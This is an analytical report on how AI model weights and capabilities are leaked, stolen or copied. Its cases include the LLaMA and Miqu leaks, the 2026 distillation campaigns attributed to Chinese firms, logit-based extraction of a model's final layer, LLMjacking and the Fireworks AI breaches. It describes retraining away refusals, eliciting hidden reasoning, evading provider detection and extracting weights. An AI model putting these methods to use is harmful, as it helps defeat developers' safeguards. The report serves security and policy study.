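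Removing copies from public sites helps a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, removal deters many casual misusers, but motivated people find the file elsewhere. The report adds that a company can fix a hosted model for every user at once but cannot make people who hold copies install a fix.

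Holders can also change the model cheaply. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables. Ordinary retraining adjusts every number in a table, about 16.8 million in a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Low-rank adaptation, the method Wang used, leaves the table as it is and learns two thin tables, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Sernau put the usual cost of adapting a model this way at about $100.

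A small separate file stores the changes to the model as thin tables of numbers and contains none of the owner's weights. People can therefore share the file openly even while the owner is having copies of the model removed.

The same method can train a model to answer requests it used to refuse. LLaMA hardly needed this, because Meta had not trained it for conversation. According to the senators' letter, LLaMA wrote a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. If a model does refuse, one person can retrain it and share the result with everyone else.

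### What the holder of a copy still needs

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND's judgement that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use a full model for "a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". The cost depends heavily on the model's size. Many people could run the smallest LLaMA at home, but a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. To leave room for working memory, a thief would probably want four servers of eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, those would cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

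Compression greatly lowers the cost of running the model. At four bits per weight, the model takes up half a terabyte and fits on one eight-chip server, which costs under $400 a day. That is too much for most hobbyists but not for a criminal group that wants the model for a week. Cost is a much bigger obstacle to using the model at scale, such as selling it to thousands of customers or running thousands of copies on AI research. The size of frontier models therefore protects well against mass misuse but poorly against a single attacker looking for a list of software flaws.

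The need for technical skill is a weaker barrier to misuse than it first appears. Days after the LLaMA leak, CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* said that adapting the model to harmful tasks would take "a fair amount of technical skill". But ten days after the leak, a hobbyist could follow published instructions instead.

Both leaked models were unusually easy to run. Meta had published LLaMA's code, and existing tools already worked with Mistral's model because it was built on Llama 2. An unreleased model from a closed company may have a design that nobody outside has seen. A thief who took only the weights would then have to work out how they fit together, which could take an expert some time but would only have to be done once.

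### Did the leaks do any damage?

Sernau thought Meta was "the one clear winner" from its own leak, because outsiders were improving its model for free and Meta could use their work in its products. Meta's later behaviour fits this view. After the senators' letter, it reaffirmed its "commitment to an open science-based approach", VentureBeat reported, and in July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta (2024) told the US Copyright Office that people had downloaded the next version, Llama 3, more than 1.2 million times within a week. Mistral also lost little, since its model was four months old and the leak drew attention to the company.

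But Meta makes its money from advertising, and Mistral already gave away some of its best models. Companies that sell access to a closed model are in a different position because, as Sernau says in the same memo, customers will not pay for a restricted model if a free one is as good. He also expected free models to overtake closed ones unless the closed companies changed course, but that has not happened. Bengio and colleagues, using Epoch AI's figures from 2025, put the best open-weight models about a year behind the closed ones. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months, so closed companies still have a lead to lose, but it is shorter.

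There is little evidence of harm to other people. The senators feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the uses of LLaMA they could cite after three months were much milder, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. *Runaway LLaMA* concluded that earlier open models had done "significantly more benefit than harm — so far". Neither side had much data, because nobody monitors privately run copies and a scam message doesn't show which model wrote it.

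A better reason to think the leaks did little harm is that the copies added little to what people could already get. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the danger that releasing a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. LLaMA was a real advance on the models then free to download, but Meta gave away a better one four and a half months later. Miqu was roughly as good as Mixtral, which was already free. Neither model could do anything as dangerous as writing a working attack on a major operating system.

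If someone had copied Mythos Preview's weights on 7 April 2026, they would have had a model better at hacking than anything free to download until about November. They would have had it for seven months instead of the two weeks the outsiders had, and Anthropic could not have shortened that period. The mild outcomes of 2023 and 2024 are therefore poor evidence about the theft of a model far ahead of those free to download.

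A stolen closed model may also be more dangerous than an equally capable open-weight one. Developers who intend to publish weights can prepare for misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues say this can resist malicious retraining ten times as well as defences added afterwards. OpenAI also tested maliciously retrained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models. A company that expects to keep its weights private may instead rely on filters at the endpoint, which would not come with the stolen weights.

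Leaks also put models in the wrong hands more often than open releases do. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Researchers who respect the licence cannot use a leaked copy to study the model or build defences. This harm remains even if the leaked model is no better than the free ones.

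### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues state that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with that if theft means breaking into the owner's systems. Meta and Mistral had both given their weights to outsiders, and the public copies apparently came from people who had them legitimately.

Two breaches in 2026 came closer. In May, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories containing Mistral's source code and training data, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected. The OECD's summary does not mention weights. In November, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, confirmed that intruders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers, according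 to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026).

The December 2025 statement therefore needs a qualification, because an intruder has now reached part of some models' weights. No company has publicly confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model.

That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The public learned about LLaMA and Miqu because the leakers wanted others to have the models. A state or a competitor would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and its owner might not notice the theft or want to announce it. Even if professional thefts were fairly common, most publicly known cases would probably still be leaks by enthusiasts.

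## Copying a model by questioning it: the distillation campaigns of 2026

A rival who can't get a model's weights can still distill the model, which means asking it questions and training another model on its answers. Distillation requires only access to an endpoint, which anyone in a permitted country can pay for if the model is released. During 2026, Anthropic and the American government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale.

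### How distillation works

The copier starts with a pretrained model of its own, the student, and picks some abilities to copy from a stronger model, the teacher. It writes questions that exercise those abilities and uses a program to produce thousands of variations. Another program sends them to the teacher's endpoint and saves the answers. If the copier can check the answers, for example by running code, it throws away the wrong ones. Then it trains the student to produce the remaining answers.

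Suppose the teacher answered question *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …],

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it. The total would be zero if the student were certain to give the teacher's answer word for word.

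An answer that includes the working is much better training material than a bare result. If the teacher replies "42", the student learns from a single token, but a page of reasoning that ends in "42" gives it hundreds of tokens to predict. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its models since o1 in 2024, partly to protect this material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, worked around such restrictions by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match how Claude reached the answer, but a student can still learn from it.

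A teacher model can also help train a student model through reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, copiers used Claude to generate training tasks for their models, and DeepSeek had it grade answers against a rubric. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it could in principle become better than its teacher.

The copier does not get the teacher's weights, its training methods, or any knowledge that the questions did not touch. The teacher's safeguards carry over only if the copier includes refusals among the examples, and Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep those safeguards. But a student can't learn from answers the teacher refused to give, so safeguards that work at the endpoint limit which dangerous abilities a copier can collect.

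### What Anthropic and the agencies reported

Distillation was suspected before 2026. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's endpoint. Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

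The counts are over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. They add up to 16.55 million, which agrees with the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges.

The total of 24,000 accounts is harder to interpret. It implies an average of about 690 exchanges per account, but Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 exchanges per account. Anthropic also describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If the total includes those accounts, many of the 24,000 were also used for purposes other than distillation.

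In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to US senators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*), 1.7 times the total for the three earlier campaigns. The alleged campaign began two months after Anthropic had described its new defences. Either the defences did not deter Alibaba, or they helped Anthropic detect more of the activity.

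The government's fullest account is the 8 September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies add StepFun and Z.AI to the list and accuse the six companies of taking billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table gives the agencies' claims, and its entry for Z.AI also relies on Pogorelec's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

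| Company | Period alleged | Some of the models questioned | Some of the abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service |
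| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, work as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide which country a request comes from. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. Their software spreads requests over many accounts and cloud services and switches to another route when a provider blocks one. It also tests the quality of the answers, in case the provider has started deliberately making them worse.

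Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. It says that DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and two of the listed models came out later that year, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that still wouldn't fit the period they give. The list of 18 models for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone train on its answers. It also counts one Google image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully, but they don't refute the main accusation, which fits Anthropic's separate figures.

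The claim about the Chinese government is weaker than the claims about the companies. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence of state direction.

### What the accused have said

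Chinese officials rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

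Moonshot has defended itself in more detail. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that on 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited a new architecture. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3.

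*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable 5 first went public on 9 June, and Xian was probably counting from the day Anthropic restored access after the model's suspension. 李 dates K3's launch to 17 July, which makes the gap 38 days, minus the time Fable 5 was suspended.

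That is far too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It may be long enough to add some answers near the end of post-training, since copiers can react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. So Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers, but most of K3's ability must have come from elsewhere. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. Huang's denial is consistent with this, because a model can be trained on a rival's answers without being a copy of the rival.

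### What the questions cost

We assume that the average question is 1,000 tokens long and the average answer 3,000, including reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 has a list price of $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received, so the question costs half a cent and the answer 7.5 cents. The table compares the resulting totals with the $140 million that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost.

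| Campaign alleged by Anthropic | Exchanges | Cost at 8 cents each | Share of $140 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $12,000 | 0.01% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | $272,000 | 0.2% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $1.04 million | 0.7% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | $2.3 million | 1.6% |

The length of the exchanges is the weakest assumption. A coding agent sends a large part of its working files with every request, so a question might be 50,000 tokens long. Each exchange would then cost 32.5 cents, and Alibaba's campaign $9.4 million, or 6.7 per cent of the cost of the training run. SecureWorld reports that transfer stations sell access at a fraction of the official price, which would lower these figures.

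Training on the answers costs very little. Alibaba's 28.8 million answers would come to 86 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so a student model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would need about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train on those tokens once. That would cost about $73,000 at the same rates.

None of this includes the student's own pretraining, which a copier still has to pay for. Distillation lets the copier skip the research, the failed experiments and the expert-written examples that went into the teacher's post-training. Companies don't publish those costs, but they are probably much more than a few million dollars.

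The same arithmetic casts doubt on the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out data obtained by distillation. The figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek said that it covered only the final training run and no earlier research. But at 8 cents each, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would add only 0.2 per cent. DeepSeek would have needed 70 million exchanges to double the figure. The agencies' argument is stronger if the missing cost they have in mind is what DeepSeek would have spent to produce data of the same quality by itself.

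### How much ability carries over

Cheap answers are worth buying only if the student model learns from them, and in 2023 there was good reason to doubt that it would. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's often liked them as much. But when tested, the models showed little or no improvement in factual knowledge, coding or problem solving on tasks that the training examples did not cover. They had learned to sound confident and well organised, and readers took this for ability. Chatbots such as Vicuna and Koala, built on the leaked LLaMA, owed some of their popularity to the same effect.

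Reasoning models changed distillation in 2025. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The retrained model solved 56.7 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest, up from 26.7 per cent for the original. Some of the gain came from a method that made the model think for longer.

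DeepSeek ran a more direct comparison in its *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025). It trained two copies of another open model with 32 billion weights, one by reinforcement learning and the other on worked answers from R1. On the same contest, the first copy scored 47.0 per cent, the second 72.6 and R1 79.8. Distillation therefore produced the better copy and closed most of the gap to R1. DeepSeek owned R1 and had its complete reasoning, so an outsider would probably get a worse result.

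The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if most of the ability was already in the student model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained students on reasoning that ended in wrong answers, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 per cent. It fell much more when they shuffled the steps of the reasoning. The students had apparently picked up the mathematics in pretraining and were now learning how to work through a problem by trying an approach, checking it and going back. In a sense they were still copying style, but this improved their results because the style was a method of working rather than a way of writing.

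On this view, distillation works well for copying what post-training adds, but not what pretraining adds. It is still valuable, because post-training accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. However, most published experiments use mathematics or short programs, and there is less evidence about long tasks such as breaking into a network.

Test results for the Chinese models suggest that distillation loses some of the original model's ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. If Z.AI trained GLM-5.2 on answers from the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, as the agencies' account suggests, GLM-5.2 remained well behind the models it was trained on. Z.AI may also have collected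 those answers too late for GLM-5.2 and used them in a later model.

### Measuring the inside of a model from outside

Distillation copies what a model does, but a different kind of questioning can recover some of its weights, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The attack exploits the limited width of the model's last step, where a fixed table turns *d* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant shared by all tokens. Subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others removes the constant.

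Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the width *d* is 2. Every prompt produces a list of five scores, and each list is a mixture of the same two columns of the table. Two prompts can give independent lists, but any third list will be a combination of those two. With a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, at most 4,096 lists can be independent, so counting the independent lists reveals the width.

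OpenAI's endpoint returned only the five most likely tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues raised five tokens at a time so that those five came out on top, and included the same reference token in every request. Each request therefore revealed four new scores, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for one prompt would take 25,000 requests.

For under $20, they recovered the whole final table of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's table would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

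OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped letting users' score adjustments affect the probabilities it returned, which blocked the cheap version of the attack. In slower versions, the attacker needs no probabilities and works out each score by raising it until the model's output changes.

The attack extracts only the last table. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that table has a billion numbers, or 0.1 per cent of the model. No published method extracts the rest of a large model this way. Later work has found other uses for the probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the directions identify a model, so an outsider can notice when a provider quietly replaces it. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and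 colleagues used probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts, and in one test raised the share they recovered exactly from 17 to 60 per cent. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found a further geometric pattern that identifies a model. They could extract it from small models but concluded that doing so was infeasible for models of commercial size.

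### Detecting a copier

A provider can block the unusual requests that the attack on the final table needs, but distillation uses ordinary ones. Anthropic cites a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods, identical timing and the technical details attached to requests helped Anthropic link accounts to companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these attributions.

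Reviewing accounts one by one would miss much of a distillation campaign. Alibaba's alleged campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, and a busy programmer could easily send more.

Providers are also likely to flag ordinary customers as copiers. Suppose a provider has 5 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other accounts would flag 23,750 copiers and 24,875 ordinary customers, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers.

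The agencies advise providers to monitor unusual use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and to share what they find with each other and with cloud services. They also advise altering the answers given to suspected copiers. According to SecureWorld, these changes could include shallower reasoning or a different style, and the provider would not tell the customer. A copier who was told would switch accounts, but an innocent company under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it and might rely on them. The advisory says that providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but providers must first recognise which customers are researchers or evaluators.

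### Is paid use an attack?

Shen reported that several AI experts objected to the July accusations, arguing that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers. American companies also distil models, and some face lawsuits for training on copyrighted books and articles, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. On this view, a customer who pays for answers and learns from them has done nothing worse than the company that sold them. As of June, US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

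The objection is right about the questions themselves, but it does not cover false identities and resellers that hide where a customer is. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the alleged campaigns depended on deceiving it about who was buying. "Fraud" would describe this better than "attack", because nobody broke into anything. But the owner loses the same lead whether or not the copier lied, so a company that worries mainly about its lead would have reason to complain even about an honest customer. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on chips and presents distillation as an argument for them, which is a reason for caution about its more general conclusions, though not about its counts.

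### Questioning an unreleased model

The objection is weak when the model is unreleased, because the developer has not offered the public access. Anyone copying the model must use someone else's access or get it from a partner who breaks an agreement. According to The Standard, Anthropic said in its June letter that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. But the alleged Alibaba campaign ended four days before the public could use any Mythos-class model, so it presumably questioned weaker ones. Questioning Mythos Preview itself would have been a more direct way to learn what it could do.

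Early access to an unreleased model mainly gives a copier more time. Without it, even a company that reacts as fast as MiniMax can't start copying until release day. If the owner holds a finished model back for six months, a copier with early access can start up to six months sooner and may have its copy ready by the time the original is released.

Even brief early access can be long enough to collect a useful training set. The *s1* experiment used 1,000 worked answers, and a program that sends one question every ten seconds would collect that many in under three hours. At one question a second, it would collect 1.2 million in two weeks, eight times what Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April apparently typed ordinary requests, but a group with a script and no strict limit on its account could have collected a useful training set. It is unknown whether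 a thousand examples would teach a student model to write exploits as well as they teach it contest mathematics.

Answers from an unreleased model may also be better training material than those from a released one. Filters may be missing or switched off, so the copier could collect examples of dangerous tasks. An endpoint meant for staff may show full reasoning or detailed probabilities that paying customers never see.

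A preview has few users, which makes detection easier because the owner's staff can look at each account and ask its holder about anything odd. But the owner has no long record of normal use to compare with, and legitimate use of a preview can look a lot like distillation. A Glasswing partner that checks its software for flaws sends a huge number of similar questions about one narrow subject and wants detailed reasoning with every answer. If someone used the partner's credential to send a few thousand more, the volume alone would probably not give them away.

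## Fireworks AI, October 2026: a breach at a company that serves other firms' models

A company that builds on AI often pays a supplier to run its models, so an intruder can attack the supplier instead of the company. In October 2026, intruders broke into the supplier Fireworks AI twice within three weeks. They accessed incomplete weights belonging to a few customers, but most of the known damage came from the data and keys that customers had shared with Fireworks.

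### What an inference provider holds

Running a trained model is called inference, and an inference provider does it for other companies. A company that wants to use an open-weight model in a product needs expensive chips and people to keep them working at all hours. Bordeaux argues in *Fireworks AI* that inference is increasingly the hard part for businesses that use existing models, and that its cost grows with use, while training happens only occasionally.

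Fireworks had 304 employees in August 2026, according to Bordeaux. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Bloomberg reporting in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

To run a model, the provider must have its weights. If a customer has retrained an open-weight model on its own data, the provider may hold the only copy outside the customer's systems. Customers also upload training and test datasets, and give the provider credentials so that jobs on its machines can fetch files or call other services. The provider also keeps billing records and may log prompts and answers. An intruder at a single provider can therefore reach many companies' models and data, and can use some of the credentials to get into those companies' own systems.

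### Two intrusions in October

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Three days later it published a first bulletin, which *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares with the company's later account. In a limited number of customer accounts, the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model does a task. These variables are named settings that a program reads when it starts, and programmers often use them to supply passwords or keys. Customers had stored keys and tokens for the evaluation jobs.

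The other intrusion began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used that incident to reach the machines and "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to the bulletin quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks says it detected the intruder the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

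Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and published a much longer list of losses on 9 November.

| What the intruder might have reached | Fireworks on 9 October | Fireworks on 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' keys and tokens | Reached in a limited number of accounts | Reached in a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing information | No sign of access | Reached |
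| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Reached in a limited set of accounts |
| Customers' models | No evidence of access | Incomplete models reached in a limited set of accounts |
| Prompts and answers passing through live services | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

Fireworks also says it does not store payment card numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), the company has found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products. By default, these products keep no customer data after a request, so an intruder could get only the data that passed through during the intrusion.

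The first bulletin may have been honest. After three days, "no evidence" may only have meant that nobody had finished reading the logs. But a customer reassured by it would have waited a month to learn that its datasets or models might have been stolen. Even the November account does not explain how the intruder first got the internal credentials, and Fireworks is still investigating.

It is also unclear whether the same group carried out both intrusions. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks linked a criminal group to the early October incident but did not say who was behind the later one. The bulletin's wording, "the unauthorized third party", reads as if the same intruder came back.

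### The trade in stolen model access

Fireworks believes the attackers wanted to sell access to language models. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. On 2 November, Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, published an account of the trade, which Greig quotes.

A key to a paid endpoint is worth money because whoever holds it can use the model and leave the bill to someone else. Some groups specialise in breaking in and finding keys, which they pass to others to sell. The seller can run a gateway that takes buyers' questions, forwards them to the real endpoint with the stolen key attached, and returns the answers. The model's owner sees ordinary requests from a paying customer and bills that customer.

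Google and Mandiant had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had run up $1 million before they cut off the access. At the 8 cents per exchange assumed earlier for distillation, $100,000 buys 1.25 million exchanges and $1 million buys 12.5 million, close to the 13 million in MiniMax's alleged campaign. A stolen key could therefore pay for a large distillation campaign, and it would also make the copier look like an established business.

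The seller pays nothing for the computation, so they can profit even at a large discount. If buyers pay a fifth of the list price, $100,000 of use earns the seller $20,000 and costs the victim the full $100,000. A daily spending limit on each key would prevent the largest bills, but it could also stop the customer's own product on a busy day.

A key to an unreleased model would be worth more per question, because buyers could not legally buy the same answers. But access would be hard to sell in bulk, because a sudden rise of a million exchanges on one preview account would be obvious. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access kept that access for about two weeks, partly by making few, ordinary requests. Someone trying to profit from such a key would probably do better to sell it to a single buyer, or to sell a few valuable answers.

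The attackers' motive does not limit the harm much. A group that breaks in looking for keys may also find model weights, and it can sell them to a competitor or a state that would never have attacked the provider itself.

### What happened to the customers

Uber, Notion (a software company) and Cursor (which makes a programming tool) have each traced an incident to Fireworks. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

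Uber lost the most sensitive personal data. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports from Uber's filings with state authorities that the breach affected 149,346 people. The intruder took images of driving licences, along with names, addresses and dates of birth. *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026) summarises Uber's notice, which says the provider told Uber on 9 October that an intruder had used compromised credentials to get into its account. Uber cut its connections to the provider and has not found any misuse of the data.

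The filings date the access to Uber's data to 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials. If both dates are right, Fireworks knew of an intruder before the access happened. Fireworks might have prevented the loss by cancelling, on 6 October, every credential that could reach customers' data, but this would also have interrupted work for many customers who turned out not to be affected.

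Responsibility for the breach is in dispute. David reports that Uber had built the cloud storage for Fireworks to use, and that its alerts did not go off when the intruder read the files. A former driver's lawsuit, filed on 17 November, names only Fireworks as a defendant. It alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage and did not protect it adequately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026).

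Cursor's case went further into the customer's own systems. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October warned of one tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace for extensions. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* listed two tampered versions and traced the attack back to Fireworks in these steps:

1. Fireworks exposed a key that Cursor had issued to it. The key opened a read-only storage area where Cursor shared data with Fireworks.
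2. The attacker copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models. A few of them contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor used. These held archived source code, support emails and further credentials.
4. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to place tampered copies of Claude Code in the cache from which Cursor delivers extensions.
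5. For about 11 hours, people who requested certain versions could receive a tampered copy. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users did.

Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when its defences blocked the attempt. The exposed sessions came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users. The original key was read-only, but the files it opened contained more powerful credentials, which led to malicious software on a channel that programmers trusted. Engineers at AI developers use the same kinds of tools, so an attacker could reach a developer's weights through a supplier that holds none of them.

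Notion learned in stages what data it had lost. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that Fireworks first contacted it on 2 November about a small dataset, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and the day after that it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data, and two days later it confirmed which data they had reached.

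That dataset contained transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI assistant. Notion had sent them to Fireworks so that it could classify them for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, and most of the chats had no label showing who wrote them or where. The contents of a chat can still identify its author, and Notion advises affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into one. Deleting the data on 4 November could not protect files that the attackers had already copied.

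The transcripts also show that a company can take little comfort from a provider's promise to keep no data. Fireworks's promise covers certain live services but not stored datasets. 杨 reports that after the breaches, Fireworks temporarily turned off self-service uploads and downloads of datasets, which suggests that it saw them as a weak point.

### What incomplete weights are worth

Fireworks said the intruder had reached "incomplete models" in a few accounts. This could mean a copy with parts missing, a model still in training, or possibly a small add-on that needs another model to work. These differ greatly in value to a thief.

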